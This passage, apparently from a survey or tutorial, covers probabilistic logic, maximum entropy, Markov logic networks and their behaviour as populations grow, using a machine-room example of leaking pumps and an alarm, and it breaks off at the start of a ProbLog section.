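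Probabilities outside the triangle can lose money for someone who bets on them. Each probability can serve as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A bettor who accepts both of the engineer's prices buys the bet on the leak for 0.3 and sells the bet on the alarm for 0.25, which leaves her 0.05 down. If a leaks, the alarm also sounds, so the two payouts cancel. If the alarm sounds without a leak in a, she pays out 1 and collects nothing. She therefore loses 0.05 in worlds 1, 3 and 5, and 1.05 in worlds 2 and 4. Bruno de Finetti's general result is that, with finitely many worlds, either some distribution matches all the prices or some combination of bets at those prices loses in every allowed world.

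The argument assumes that the bettor will trade in either direction at her stated prices, which a cautious person may refuse to do. Her loss is also only as certain as the hard constraint. If someone cuts the wire and a leaks silently, she wins 0.95.

When a linear program has no solution, the result doesn't show which number to change. Nilsson suggests moving to a nearby coherent point, with larger adjustments to the less trusted numbers. An engineer who trusts the pump data more than the alarm data would raise the alarm's probability to 0.3. Adamčík and Wilmers, in *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning*, study conflicts between people. Suppose one safety expert gives a valve a 4 per cent chance of mechanical failure and another gives it 8 per cent. Their "social entropy process" looks for the distribution with the smallest total divergence from the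 distributions that each expert allows. For the valve alone, this gives about 5.7 per cent, slightly below the average.

### What it takes to fix one model

Two more numbers would determine the machine room's distribution. If both pumps leak with probability 0.06 and a false alarm has probability 0.01, the five equations have exactly one solution, the example model from the first section. In larger rooms, though, the available numbers soon become too few. Twenty pumps have 2²⁰ patterns of leaks, so specifying all their probabilities takes 1,048,575 numbers. Bayesian networks need far fewer because their diagrams assert many independences, and every properly built network defines exactly one distribution.

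Quantifiers seem to make matters worse, since "some pump leaks" needs a probability as well. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that, under one condition, they don't. Take a language with names c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and any coherent probabilities for its ground sentences, the ones without variables. These probabilities extend in exactly one way to every first-order sentence such that, for each formula φ,

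P(∃x φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(c₁) or … or φ(cₙ)) as n grows.

If infinitely many named pumps each leak independently with probability 0.3, at least one of the first n leaks with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, so "some pump leaks" has probability 1.

The condition in effect assumes that everything that matters has a name. It excludes the unnamed pump behind the panel, which could otherwise make "some pump leaks" likely even if every named pump is certainly dry. It also limits the support that evidence can give to general laws. *Unifying Logic and Probability* notes that defining a unique model this way requires a probability for every ground sentence, plus constraints on infinitely many existential ones. Few modellers can specify that much, and one remedy is to write a partial theory and let a general principle complete it.

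### Maximum entropy

Nilsson proposed completing the theory with the distribution that has the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is highest when all worlds are equally probable and zero when one world is certain. The justification for this maximum entropy principle, which Jaynes championed, is that the chosen distribution adds the least information beyond the constraints.

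For the pumps the calculation is short. No constraint distinguishes between the two dry worlds, so they get equal shares: p₁ = p₂ = (0.5 + p₅) / 2. Setting the derivative of the entropy with respect to p₅ to zero gives p₁ × p₅ = p₃ × p₄. Substituting for each term turns this into

p₅² − 1.5 p₅ + 0.12 = 0,

and the root between 0 and 0.2 is p₅ ≈ 0.085. The five probabilities are then about 0.292, 0.292, 0.215, 0.115 and 0.085.

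| Sentence | Range | Maximum entropy | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 0.3 to 1 | 0.708 | 0.45 |
| a or b leaks | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.44 |
| Both leak | 0 to 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| a leaks, given the alarm | 0.3 to 1 | 0.424 | 0.667 |

In the solution, each world's probability is a starting factor of 0.292, multiplied by 0.736 if a leaks and by 0.394 if b leaks. Nilsson, following Cheeseman, derives this product form for any set of sentence probabilities, and Markov logic uses the same form with weights fitted to data.

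Two of the answers look odd to anyone who has worked with alarms. The alarm sounds on seven days in ten because the method treats a false alarm as exactly as likely as silence when both pumps are dry. The program's input doesn't include the fact that engineers design alarms to stay quiet then. The leaks are also no longer independent. Finding a leak in a raises the probability of a leak in b from 0.2 to 0.28, although nothing in the notes connects the pumps. The extra dry world causes this as well, by raising the probability that neither pump leaks. Since the marginals are fixed, P(neither leaks) always equals 0.5 + P(both leak), so P(both leak) rises by the same amount.

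Applying the principle in causal order removes this link between the pumps. Maximising entropy over the leaks alone makes them independent, so the probability that both pumps leak is 0.06. Maximising it again over the alarm, given the leaks, gives the alarm a probability of 0.72. That figure still includes false alarms, and only a stated probability for them would lower it.

### The case for maximum entropy

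Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská argued for maximum entropy without appealing to information, starting instead from rules that any sensible way of completing partial knowledge should follow. Adamčík and Wilmers describe two of these rules. *Language invariance* requires that adding new atoms, with no knowledge about them, not change the old answers. The *irrelevant information principle* requires the same even when there is knowledge about the new atoms, as long as it doesn't mention the old ones. For example, a note about the canteen fridge should not change the forecast for the pumps. Maximum entropy obeys both rules, while almost all other commonly used methods break the irrelevant information principle. Paris and Vencovská proved that maximum entropy is the only method that satisfies their full list, and Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argued that one common-sense principle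 is enough to single it out.

The second argument is about counting. Suppose an engineer keeps a daily log for 100 days, and a leaks on 30 of them and b on 20. The days could split among the five worlds as in the example model (55, 1, 24, 14 and 6) or roughly as in the maximum-entropy distribution (29, 29, 22, 12 and 8). Nearly 300 trillion times as many logs have the second split. The number of logs with a given set of proportions grows roughly as e^(N × H), where N is the number of days and H is the entropy of those proportions in natural logarithms. So for large N, nearly all the logs that fit the constraints have proportions close to the maximum-entropy distribution.

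*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) turned this kind of counting into a general method called random worlds. The method treats all first-order worlds with N objects as equally likely, discards those that contradict the knowledge base, and finds the fraction of the rest in which the query is true. The degree of belief is the limit of that fraction as N grows. If about 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and Eric has jaundice, the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8. This derives a belief about an individual from a statistic without separately assuming that Eric was picked at random. The method also uses statistics about a narrower group over broader ones when it has both, and facts such as Eric's being a child don't affect the result if nothing links them to hepatitis.

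In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller prove that the random-worlds method gives exactly the maximum-entropy answer for constraints of Nilsson's kind. Their result applies only to one-place predicates, such as Leaks(x). For relations between objects, such as "x infected y", the connection seems to disappear, and they suspect that maximum entropy has no role.

The counting argument relies on the assumption that all logs are equally likely. The mechanism of a real alarm makes a log with false alarms on 29 days out of 100 extremely improbable. The argument therefore applies only when the modeller knows nothing beyond the constraints, and in a machine room the modeller usually knows more.

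### Answers that depend on the description

Even complete ignorance doesn't determine the probabilities, because the modeller still has to choose the atoms. Suppose the modeller splits "a false alarm" into three kinds, caused by dust, vibration or a short circuit, and gives no probabilities for them. There are now four dry worlds, and the alarm is silent in only one of them. This finer vocabulary raises the alarm's probability from 0.708 to 0.847 and the probability that both pumps leak from 0.085 to 0.111.

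Halpern and Koller give simpler cases in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. If we have no information and the only atom is "colourful", maximum entropy gives an object probability 1/2 of being colourful. If the atoms are instead "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means any of the three, the probability is 7/8, because only one of the eight worlds has no colour. If we know only that half of birds fly, maximum entropy gives a thing probability 1/2 of being a bird when the atoms are "bird" and "flies". The probability is 2/3 when the atoms are "bird" and "flying bird", because the thing is then a non-bird in one of three possible worlds.

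This is compatible with Paris and Vencovská's rules. Language invariance only covers new atoms with no knowledge attached, and a definition of "colourful" is knowledge. The irrelevant information principle doesn't apply to the wiring rule either, because the rule mentions both the alarm and the pumps. Yet the rule excludes no pattern of leaks, so it seems strange that it changes the probability of both pumps leaking from 0.06 to 0.085. *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) calls the claim that maximum entropy depends on language a misunderstanding. This is right in the sense of language invariance, but it doesn't help a modeller who has to decide how many kinds of false alarm to list.

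Halpern and Koller ask whether a better method could avoid the problem. They call a method robust if its conclusions about one set of worlds never change when constraints are added that link those worlds to others without restricting the original set. The wiring rule is a constraint of this kind. They prove that every robust method is essentially entailment, which gives only the bounds. A more lenient definition requires only that conclusions stay the same after translation into another vocabulary. It allows some methods that go beyond entailment, but they can't assume by default that two unrelated facts are independent.

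Bounds, however, leave many questions open. Knowing that birds fly with probability at least 0.9 entails nothing useful about red birds. To conclude something about them, we have to treat the choice of vocabulary as informative. Halpern and Koller accept this and propose methods whose conclusions stay the same under a chosen class of translations. For example, "colourful" may be translated as "red, blue or green", but "red" may not be translated as "sparrow".

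Paris and Vencovská's *In defense of the maximum entropy inference process* (1997; abstract on PhilArchive) replies to the objection that not knowing about a dependence is different from knowing that there is none, and to the charge of representation dependence. The first objection is strongest when a decision depends on the joint event. If a plant can survive one leak but not two, it matters that the engineers' numbers allow a probability of 0.2 for both leaks, whether or not 0.085 is the most natural guess.

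Another weakness of random worlds, shared with Carnap's equal weights, is that it doesn't learn from samples. Bacchus and colleagues report that if 90 per cent of the birds in a sample fly, the method still gives a bird outside the sample a probability of 1/2 of flying. Their variant, random propensities, assumes an unknown tendency to fly and learns about it from each observation. But it learns too readily, and from "all giraffes are tall" it concludes that almost everything is tall.

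### The cost of bounds

Bounds avoid these choices but can take a lot of computation. The linear program has one unknown per world or, in Nilsson's version, one per consistent assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. In 1986 Nilsson considered a dozen sentences impractical. That many sentences give at most 4,096 unknowns, which a modern solver handles quickly, but each further sentence can double the number. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) notes that Nilsson's method may never get as far as writing down its equations, and favours a procedure that rules out values step by step, so stopping early still leaves a usable interval.

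Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved in 1990 that deciding whether a set of such assertions is coherent is NP-complete, like ordinary propositional satisfiability. It can't be easier, since satisfiability is the special case in which every sentence has probability 1. It is no harder because a solvable program with k equations always has a solution in which at most k worlds have positive probability, and such a short list can be checked quickly however many worlds there are. The pumps have three equations, and one solution gives probability 0.7 to no leaks, 0.1 to a leak in a alone and 0.2 to leaks in both.

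No general procedure exists for first-order sentences, as Bacchus points out, because no algorithm can always decide whether they are consistent. Another way to reduce computation is to leave out some logical constraints. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) describes treating each sentence's probability as a separate variable and linking the variables only by a chosen list of inequalities. Linear programming then takes polynomial time, but the program enforces only the logical connections on the list. If the modeller omits "the alarm is at least as probable as a leak in a", the alarm's lower bound falls to whatever the other inequalities imply.

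### Bounds without assuming independence

Many rule-based systems avoid the problem by assuming that their input facts are independent, which gives a single answer. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) shows how wrong that answer can be. It presents Praline, an extension of Datalog, a language of if-then rules for databases and program analysis. In an invented medical example, a patient has chest pain but has not yet had any tests. The probability of an abnormal heart trace is 0.03, and the probability of high troponin, a marker of heart damage, is 0.02. If troponin is high, the trace is abnormal with probability 0.9. The probability of both findings is therefore 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, but assuming independence would make it 0.0006. The probability of heart disease is between 0.015 and 0.021, but assuming independence gives 0.0007.

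In Praline, the user groups the facts that may be correlated and states whatever conditional probabilities they know. A group of n facts has 2ⁿ unknown probabilities, one for each combination of true and false. Facts in different groups are independent, so their probabilities multiply, which makes the optimisation non-linear and harder than Nilsson's.

One of their examples asks whether a path leads from node 1 to node 7 of a network. Every path starts with the link from 1 to 2, which exists with probability 0.6. It then runs through node 5 or node 6. The links from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 6 each have probability 0.6 and may be correlated, and the final links to 7 have probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. If q is the probability that both of the correlated links exist, the path exists with probability

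0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 × q) = 0.54 − 0.336q.

The user also states how each of the two links depends on a third, which restricts q to between 0.378 and 0.582. The path's probability is therefore between 0.344 and 0.413, which Wang and colleagues round outwards to 0.34 and 0.42. Assuming independence would give q = 0.36, which is below its permitted range, and a path probability of 0.419, slightly more than the user's numbers allow.

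Solving the optimisation exactly is too slow for large programs, so Praline first works out which facts are positively or negatively correlated. It uses these correlations to compute rough bounds, here 0.288 to 0.467, then tightens them until they are within a chosen distance of the true bounds. With a tolerance of 0.05, it reaches 0.338 to 0.417. Wang and colleagues tested it on 30 programs, some with hundreds of thousands of facts. The tests included detecting code that leaks secrets through its power consumption, where wrongly assuming independence can understate the danger.

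## Weighting rules with Markov logic

Markov logic starts from rules, whereas bounds and maximum entropy start from stated probabilities. The modeller writes first-order formulas and gives each one a numerical weight, and the weights determine a single distribution over the possible worlds. Richardson and Domingos proposed the method in 2006. In *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, Domingos and Lowd (2019) call it the most widely used way of unifying logical and statistical AI, although Domingos is not a neutral judge because he helped develop it.

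### From weights to probabilities

A Markov logic network is a list of formulas with weights. Together with a finite list of named objects, it gives each world the probability

P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …).

Here w₁ is the weight of the first formula, n₁ is the number of its groundings that are true in that world, and so on for the other formulas. The exponential is the world's score, and Z is the sum of all the scores, so dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each true grounding of a formula with weight w multiplies the world's score by e^w, so a weight of ln 10 multiplies the score by 10, a weight of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative weight lowers it.

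Domingos and Lowd's smallest example has one object and one rule, "if R, then S", with weight w. Three of the four worlds satisfy the rule, and each has a score of e^w. The fourth, where R is true and S is false, has a score of 1. The probability of S given R is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), which is 10/11 when w is ln 10 and approaches 1 as w grows. In the limit of infinite weight, the rule becomes a hard constraint.

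Formulas with finite weights may contradict one another. Every world still has a score, and the weights of the conflicting formulas determine which worlds are more probable.

The "network" in the name is a Markov network, which resembles a Bayesian network, but its lines have no arrows. It has a node for each ground atom, and a line joins two atoms if they appear together in a grounding of some formula. In the machine room, the wiring rule joins each leak to the alarm, but nothing joins the two leaks directly.

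### The pumps again

Suppose a modeller keeps the wiring rule hard and wants pump a to leak with probability 0.3 and pump b with probability 0.2. The odds of those leaks are 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so the obvious weights are ln(3/7) on Leaks(a) and ln(1/4) on Leaks(b). The table gives the results, first with the hard rule and then with the same rule at weight ln 10.

| Pump a | Pump b | Alarm | Hard rule | Rule with weight ln 10 |
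|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | silent | 0.359 | 0.350 |
| dry | dry | sounds | 0.359 | 0.350 |
| leaks | dry | sounds | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| dry | leaks | sounds | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| leaks | leaks | sounds | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| leaks | dry | silent | 0 | 0.015 |
| dry | leaks | silent | 0 | 0.009 |
| leaks | leaks | silent | 0 | 0.0004 |

With the hard rule, the five possible worlds score 1, 1, 3/7, 1/4 and 3/28, which sum to 78/28. Pump a leaks with probability 15/78 (0.192), pump b leaks with probability 10/78 (0.128), and the alarm sounds with probability 50/78 (0.641). Neither leak has the intended probability. Conditioning on the wiring rule in the first section also gave 0.192 for pump a.

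A formula's weight is the difference in log probability between two worlds that differ only in whether the formula is true. If the alarm is sounding, pump a can go from dry to leaking without breaking the rule, so the odds of a leak are 3 to 7 and its probability is 0.3. If the alarm is silent, the rule forbids a leak. The alarm sounds with probability 0.641, so the overall probability of a leak is 0.641 × 0.3, or 0.192. A formula's weight equals its log-odds only if it shares no atoms with any other formula.

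Giving the rule a weight of ln 10 makes all eight worlds possible. A world with a silent alarm and one leaking pump breaks one grounding of the rule and is penalized by a factor of 10. With two leaking pumps, the factor is 100. The rule holds for both pumps with probability 0.976. The engineer's finding that pump a is leaking while the alarm is silent now has probability 0.015, so the model can be conditioned on it.

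Evidence from the groundings also adds up. The alarm sounds with probability 10/11 if only pump a leaks and 100/101 if both pumps leak.

### Learning the weights and the rules

Since a formula's probability can't be read off its weight alone, people usually fit weights to data. The standard method chooses the weights that make the data most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a formula's weight is the number of the formula's true groundings in the data minus the number expected under the current model. If the slope is positive, the weight goes up.

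In the engineer's log of 100 days, a leaks on 30 days and b on 20. At the starting weights, the expected counts are only 19.2 for a and 12.8 for b, so learning raises both weights. They stop at about −0.31 and −0.93, where the expected counts equal the observed ones. The result is the maximum-entropy distribution from the previous section, in which the alarm has probability 0.708.

Suppose the log follows the example model from the first section, so that the alarm sounds on 45 days and only one of those is a false alarm. In the fitted model, the expected number of alarm days is 71. Adding the formula "the alarm sounds" with its own weight lowers this to 45, but the expected number of false alarms is then about eight instead of one. This happens because the graph has no line between the two leaks, which forces them to be independent given the alarm. Adding the formula "a and b both leak" removes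 that restriction and makes the fit exact. The weights are then ln(1/55) for the alarm, ln 24 for a leak in a, ln 14 for a leak in b, and ln(1/56) for the pair. The weight for a leak in pump a is about +3.2 even though a leaks on fewer than a third of the days, so a large positive weight doesn't mean that a usually leaks.

Larger models need shortcuts because computing the expected counts means summing over all the worlds, which is rarely feasible. Domingos and Lowd describe a substitute, pseudo-likelihood, which uses the probability of each atom given the true values of all the others. It is much faster to compute, but it can produce poor weights when a query depends on a long chain of inferences. If the modeller knows in advance which atoms will be evidence and which queries, it is better to maximise the probability of the queries given the evidence. A few random samples can then approximate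 the expected counts. One large example, such as a single social network, can be enough data because all the groundings of a formula share its weight.

A program can also learn the formulas themselves. A typical search starts with each atom as its own formula, so that longer formulas only have to capture how atoms depend on each other, as "both leak" did for the pumps. It then adds one predicate at a time, each sharing a variable with the rest of the formula, and keeps the candidates that most improve the pseudo-likelihood. The search can also shorten rules that an expert wrote by hand. Domingos and Lowd advise using an expert's rules when they exist. However, the same knowledge can often be written in several ways, such as one "if and only if" or two separate implications, and some work better than others.

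### What people have used it for

Most applications involve many related objects whose labels depend on each other. In the standard example, friends tend to have similar smoking habits, and smoking tends to cause cancer. Neither rule holds for everyone, but with weights they give a reasonable model of a social network, in which evidence about Anna changes the predictions for her friend Bob.

Researchers have used the same approach to label web pages and to predict what proteins do, which proteins interact, and who advises whom in a computer science department. The SNE system builds a network of concepts from statements that another program has extracted from text. Its rules make the truth of a statement depend on which groups the statement's objects and relation belong to, and it found thousands of these groups in millions of statements within a few hours. Another system learned to translate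 sentences into logical forms without annotated examples, using a network of only four rules. Free software includes Alchemy, the oldest and broadest toolkit, and Tuffy, which tracks groundings in a database.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Probabilistic soft logic also uses weighted formulas, but its atoms can have any truth value from 0 to 1. A rule "if A, then B" is fully satisfied when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise the penalty grows with the gap between them and with the rule's weight. If "a leaks" has value 0.6 and "the alarm sounds" has value 0.2, the wiring rule has a gap of 0.4. Finding the most probable combination of values is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for large networks.

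The drawback is that soft logic treats evidence differently. Suppose ten pumps each have a leak value of 0.6. An alarm value of 0.6 satisfies all ten groundings completely, so the other nine pumps add nothing to the first. Domingos and Lowd point out that many weak, independent sources of evidence therefore don't combine into strong evidence. In ordinary Markov logic they do, as the increase from 10/11 to 100/101 showed. The values in soft logic are degrees of truth, so 0.6 should not be read as the probability of an alarm.

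### More pumps in the room

So far the room has had two pumps. A first-order rule is supposed to apply to any number of pumps, so it is natural to fit the weights in one room and use them in a room with a different number.

Let the room have n identical pumps, and let the single formula Leaks(x) have weight ln(1/4), while the wiring rule stays hard. If the alarm sounds, every pattern of leaks is allowed. Each pump contributes a factor of 1 if it is dry and 1/4 if it leaks, so the scores of all the patterns sum to (1 + 1/4)ⁿ, or 1.25ⁿ. If the alarm is silent, every pump must be dry, and that one world scores 1. This gives

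P(Alarm) = 1.25ⁿ / (1.25ⁿ + 1).

Given the alarm, a particular pump leaks with probability (1/4) / (5/4) = 0.2. Without the alarm it can't leak, so

P(Leaks(a)) = 0.2 × 1.25ⁿ / (1.25ⁿ + 1).

| Number of pumps | A given pump leaks | The alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 0.181 | 0.903 |
| 50 | 0.200 | above 0.999 |

The alarm should sound more often in a bigger room, since ten pumps that leak independently with probability 0.2 would set it off with probability 0.893 even without false alarms. The second column is harder to justify, because installing nine more pumps shouldn't make the first one more likely to leak, and no rule describes pumps affecting each other.

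Fitting the weight in a small room doesn't give the right probability in a larger one. In a room with one pump, a weight of ln(1/2) gives a leak probability of exactly 0.2, but in a room with ten pumps, the same weight gives each pump a leak probability of 0.328.

Russell argued in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that weights trained with one number of objects don't generalise to another, and that irrelevant objects can change a model's prediction "to an arbitrary extent". The pump example is milder, because the leak probability never exceeds 0.2.

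In a worse case, a pump has n sensors, and the rule "if a sensor flags the pump, the pump leaks" has weight ln 10. Nobody has read any of the sensors. If the pump leaks, the rule holds whether or not a given sensor has flagged it, so each sensor contributes a factor of 10 + 10 = 20 to the total score. If the pump is dry, a sensor contributes 10 if it hasn't flagged the pump and 1 if it has, for a factor of 11. The odds of a leak are therefore (20/11)ⁿ. One unread sensor puts the probability of a leak at 0.645, and ten put it at 0.997. With a much smaller weight, the same effect takes more sensors. At weight 0.1, a hundred unread sensors give a probability of 0.992.

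### Rescaling the weights

The sensor rule has the same form as the example in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (2018), where Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the many groundings containing one atom push its probability to an extreme. David Poole and colleagues had described this behaviour in 2014 for a small class of formulas, where the limiting probability doesn't depend on the size of the weight. A longer 2019 paper by Mittal's group extended that account and corrected part of it.

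They fix this by dividing each weight by a number that depends on the population. For each atom in a formula, they count the groundings that contain one particular instance of that atom, and the largest count is the divisor. In the sensor rule, "the pump leaks" appears in n groundings and "sensor y flags the pump" in only one, so the weight becomes (ln 10) / n. As n grows, the odds of a leak now approach √10, and the probability approaches 0.76 instead of 1. A different weight would give a different limit, so the weight matters again.

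Mittal and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data about friends and smokers. They trained on populations of 20 to 100 people and tested on 50 to 1,000, with all the friendships and half of the smoking habits given. The methods did equally well on the smaller populations. On larger ones, accuracy dropped drastically for ordinary Markov logic and for an earlier method that learns from several populations how the weights should change with size. The rescaled version lost much less accuracy. In these data, people have friends across the whole population as well as in their own group, so the expected number of friends per person rises from about 17 in a population of 100 to about 120 in a population of 1,000. The original weights would probably have done better if the number of friends per person had stayed the same.

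Rescaling doesn't always work, as the wiring rule shows. The rule is equivalent to "if the alarm is silent, pump x is dry", which has the form of one of two counterexamples in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021). Suppose the rule has a finite weight w and the leaks have no weights. If the alarm sounds, each pump satisfies the rule whether it leaks or not, and contributes a factor of 2e^w. If the alarm is silent, each pump contributes a factor of e^w + 1, which is smaller for any positive w. With many pumps, the alarm is therefore almost certain to sound, and each pump then leaks with probability 1/2, regardless of w.

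Dividing w by n makes the alarm's limiting probability depend on w. But it also brings the weight of each grounding close to zero, so a pump has nearly even odds of leaking even when the alarm is silent. Its overall leak probability still approaches 1/2, whatever the value of w. No single divisor suits both the alarm and the leaks, because the alarm appears in n groundings and each leak in only one. Weitkämper regards this need to combine different counts into one number as the method's main technical weakness, and doubts that a cleverer way of combining them would fix it.

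Weitkämper's alternative is to use a directed model. In relational logistic regression, the relations form a directed graph without cycles, and the weighted formulas for a relation determine its probability given the relations that point to it. Each formula then sets the probability of one atom, so the divisor can be chosen for that atom alone. Weitkämper proves that the limiting probabilities depend on the weights when they are scaled this way, and gives an algorithm to compute these limits. The limits also serve as approximations for large populations, and the work needed to compute them doesn't grow with the population.

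Whether to rescale the weights depends on what is being modelled. Unscaled weights make the number of influences matter, while scaled weights make the proportion matter. Unscaled weights are right if ten leaking neighbours do more damage to a pump than one. If the training data is a random sample from a larger plant, a pump has fewer neighbours in the sample than in reality but roughly the same proportion of leaking ones, so Weitkämper recommends scaling.

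### What happens in very large populations

Weights can keep their influence as the population grows, even without rescaling. Koponen's *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks* (2025) analyses languages with a single property, such as leaking, and formulas without quantifiers. In large populations, the proportion of objects with the property settles near one of a few values determined by the formulas and weights. In one example, each ordered pair of objects multiplies a world's score by 4 if exactly one of them has the property, by 2 if neither does, and by 1 if both do. The proportion then approaches 1/3 as the population grows. In a population of six, the chance that exactly two objects have the property is already 0.82.

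The same analysis compares Markov logic networks with lifted Bayesian networks, which are Bayesian networks with rules that cover whole classes of objects. Russell's second group of methods belongs to this family. Suppose a Markov logic network doubles a world's score for every ordered pair of pumps in the same state, counting each pump as paired with itself. With four pumps, the probability that all leak or none does is 0.93, and with five it is 0.98. As the number of pumps grows, the probability of each of these two outcomes approaches 1/2. No lifted Bayesian network with "leaks" as its only property can approximate this distribution. Its arrows may not form a cycle, so one pump's leak can't depend on another's, and all the leaks are independent. Koponen gives flu as a practical case, since one person's chance of having it depends on how many others do.

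In the other direction, a lifted Bayesian network can make each of a plant's n pumps leak independently with probability 1/n, so that a plant of any size has one leak on average. No Markov logic network with quantifier-free formulas matches this distribution for all large n, because the log-odds of a leak would have to be roughly −ln n, while the exponent in such a network is always a polynomial in the numbers of leaking and dry pumps. Generative AI found the whole proof, and Koponen rewrote it to make it easier to follow.

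Both results assume a fixed vocabulary, and the first depends heavily on that assumption. A Bayesian network with one added hidden variable, such as a pressure surge that makes every pump leak, can reproduce the all-or-none pattern arbitrarily closely in a large plant. A modeller choosing between the two families therefore has to ask whether the objects influence each other directly or share a cause that the model can include.

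Koponen's next result concerns the probability that a rule holds everywhere, such as the rule that nobody in a friendship network has more than some fixed number of friends. Richardson and Domingos had shown that, for a fixed population, raising the rule's weight brings this probability as close to 1 as desired. For a fixed weight, however large, the probability approaches 0 as the population grows. A weight that makes the rule 99 per cent certain to hold in a small group therefore leaves it almost certain to be broken in a large enough one.

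Another of Koponen's theorems implies that violations nevertheless remain rare. The number of groundings that break the rule grows no faster than the square of the population, whereas the total number of groundings grows at least as its cube. The rule therefore holds for nearly every group of people to which it applies, but not for all of them. The softened wiring rule, by contrast, is very likely to hold without exception when there are many pumps, because one sounding alarm satisfies every grounding at once. With fifty pumps and the earlier weights of ln 10 for the rule and ln(1/4) for each leak, the probability that it does so is above 0.9999. A modeller who needs a universal statement to hold in populations of any size should make it a hard constraint.

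In *Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network*, Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) add a relation between objects, such as "x feeds y", and ask whether the probability of every first-order sentence approaches a limit as the population grows. The probabilities may all approach 0 or 1, which logicians call a 0–1 law; they may all approach limits that are not always 0 or 1; or some may not approach any limit.

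All three occur with the same formulas, and the weights that produce them can be arbitrarily close together. Here is their example with its small number set to 0.001. The weights apply to ordered pairs of pumps, depending on whether both, neither or only one leaks.

| Both leak | Both dry | One of each | A very large plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | All pumps leak; 0–1 law |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0015 | All leak or none does, with probability 1/2 each; every sentence has a limit of 0, 1/2 or 1 |
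| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Nearly all leak, and the number of dry pumps grows as ln n; some sentence has no limit |

In the last row, the dry pumps form a small group that keeps growing. Tousinejad and Koponen use the relation among its members to encode arithmetic, which lets them build a sentence whose probability never converges.

These statements are about limits, and with weights this small the limit is far away. In the second row, fewer than about 2,000 pumps would most likely split evenly between leaking and dry, because an even split can occur in far more ways. The all-or-none pattern appears only in larger plants. The practical danger is therefore greatest when a model is moved between domains of very different sizes, since a small test may not reveal the problem and a small error in a learned weight may go unnoticed.

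If every weight is divided by n, the three cases reduce to one. Tousinejad and Koponen prove that a 0–1 law then always holds and that the limiting probabilities of first-order sentences don't depend on the weights. The weights still affect what share of the pumps leak, but a first-order sentence can't express a share. "Some pump leaks" has limiting probability 1 and "every pump leaks" has limiting probability 0 whether the share is a tenth or nine tenths.

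### Russell's critics and his reply

Soon after Russell's article appeared in 2015, Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik objected in a letter to Communications of the ACM. They wrote that Russell had ignored statistical relational learning, which studies how to learn such models, and had confused Markov logic with Nilsson's probabilistic logic. In Nilsson's logic each formula is a single constraint, whereas a Markov logic formula is a template with one feature per grounding. They said his claims about numbers of objects and irrelevant objects were wrong because Markov logic networks include first-order Bayesian networks, which don't have those problems. They also disputed that inference was still too slow and that little was known about feasible ways to learn a model's structure.

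Russell replied that he had cited 10 of the 13 chapters on languages and systems in the field's main textbook. He wrote that efficient general algorithms for these tasks would be excellent news if they existed, since the tasks include the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. He didn't return to the question of how many objects there are.

Later mathematics supports Russell on that question for Markov logic as people ordinarily use it. In the sensor example, unread and irrelevant objects can change a prediction substantially. Work by Mittal's group, Weitkämper and Koponen confirms that the effect of fixed weights can change or disappear as the population changes. Kersting himself had described part of the problem in the 2014 paper he wrote with Poole.

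The letter's argument has some merit. A Markov logic network can imitate a Bayesian network if the modeller adds formulas that cancel the unwanted effects, which Domingos and Lowd call normalising the weights locally. For the pumps, it is enough to add the formula "no pump leaks" with weight ln(1/2). The two dry worlds, with the alarm silent or sounding, then score 1/2 each, so their total is 1, the same as for every other pattern of leaks before the leak weights apply. The scores now sum to 1.25ⁿ, and each pump leaks with probability 0.2 whether the room has one pump or fifty. But the modeller has to add such formulas deliberately, and learning weights in the usual way won't have the same effect. Koponen's 1/n example also limits the general claim, since no quantifier-free network with fixed weights imitates that Bayesian network at every size.

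Domingos and Lowd also defend ordinary weights on practical grounds, arguing that populations tend to differ far more in how many objects they contain than in how many relations each object has, and that irrelevant objects cancel out of conditional probabilities. The examples support both points, but only under certain conditions. Once the alarm has sounded, each pump leaks with probability 0.2 in a room of any size. Once somebody has read the sensors, those that didn't flag the pump have no effect, and k flags make the odds of a leak 10ᵏ. But unread sensors don't cancel, and ordinary weights failed in the friends-and-smokers test, where the number of relations per person grew with the population. Attaching the probability to the leak itself is a more direct way to make it 0.2 in every room before anyone has looked at the alarm.

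## Attaching probabilities to the facts of a logic program

A probabilistic logic program puts all the randomness into simple facts, such as "pump a leaks", and derives everything else from rules that always hold. ProbLog, a language that dates from 2007 and extends the logic programming language Prolog, describes the machine room in three lines:

```
0.3::leaks(a).
0.2::leaks(b).
alarm :- leaks(X).
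```

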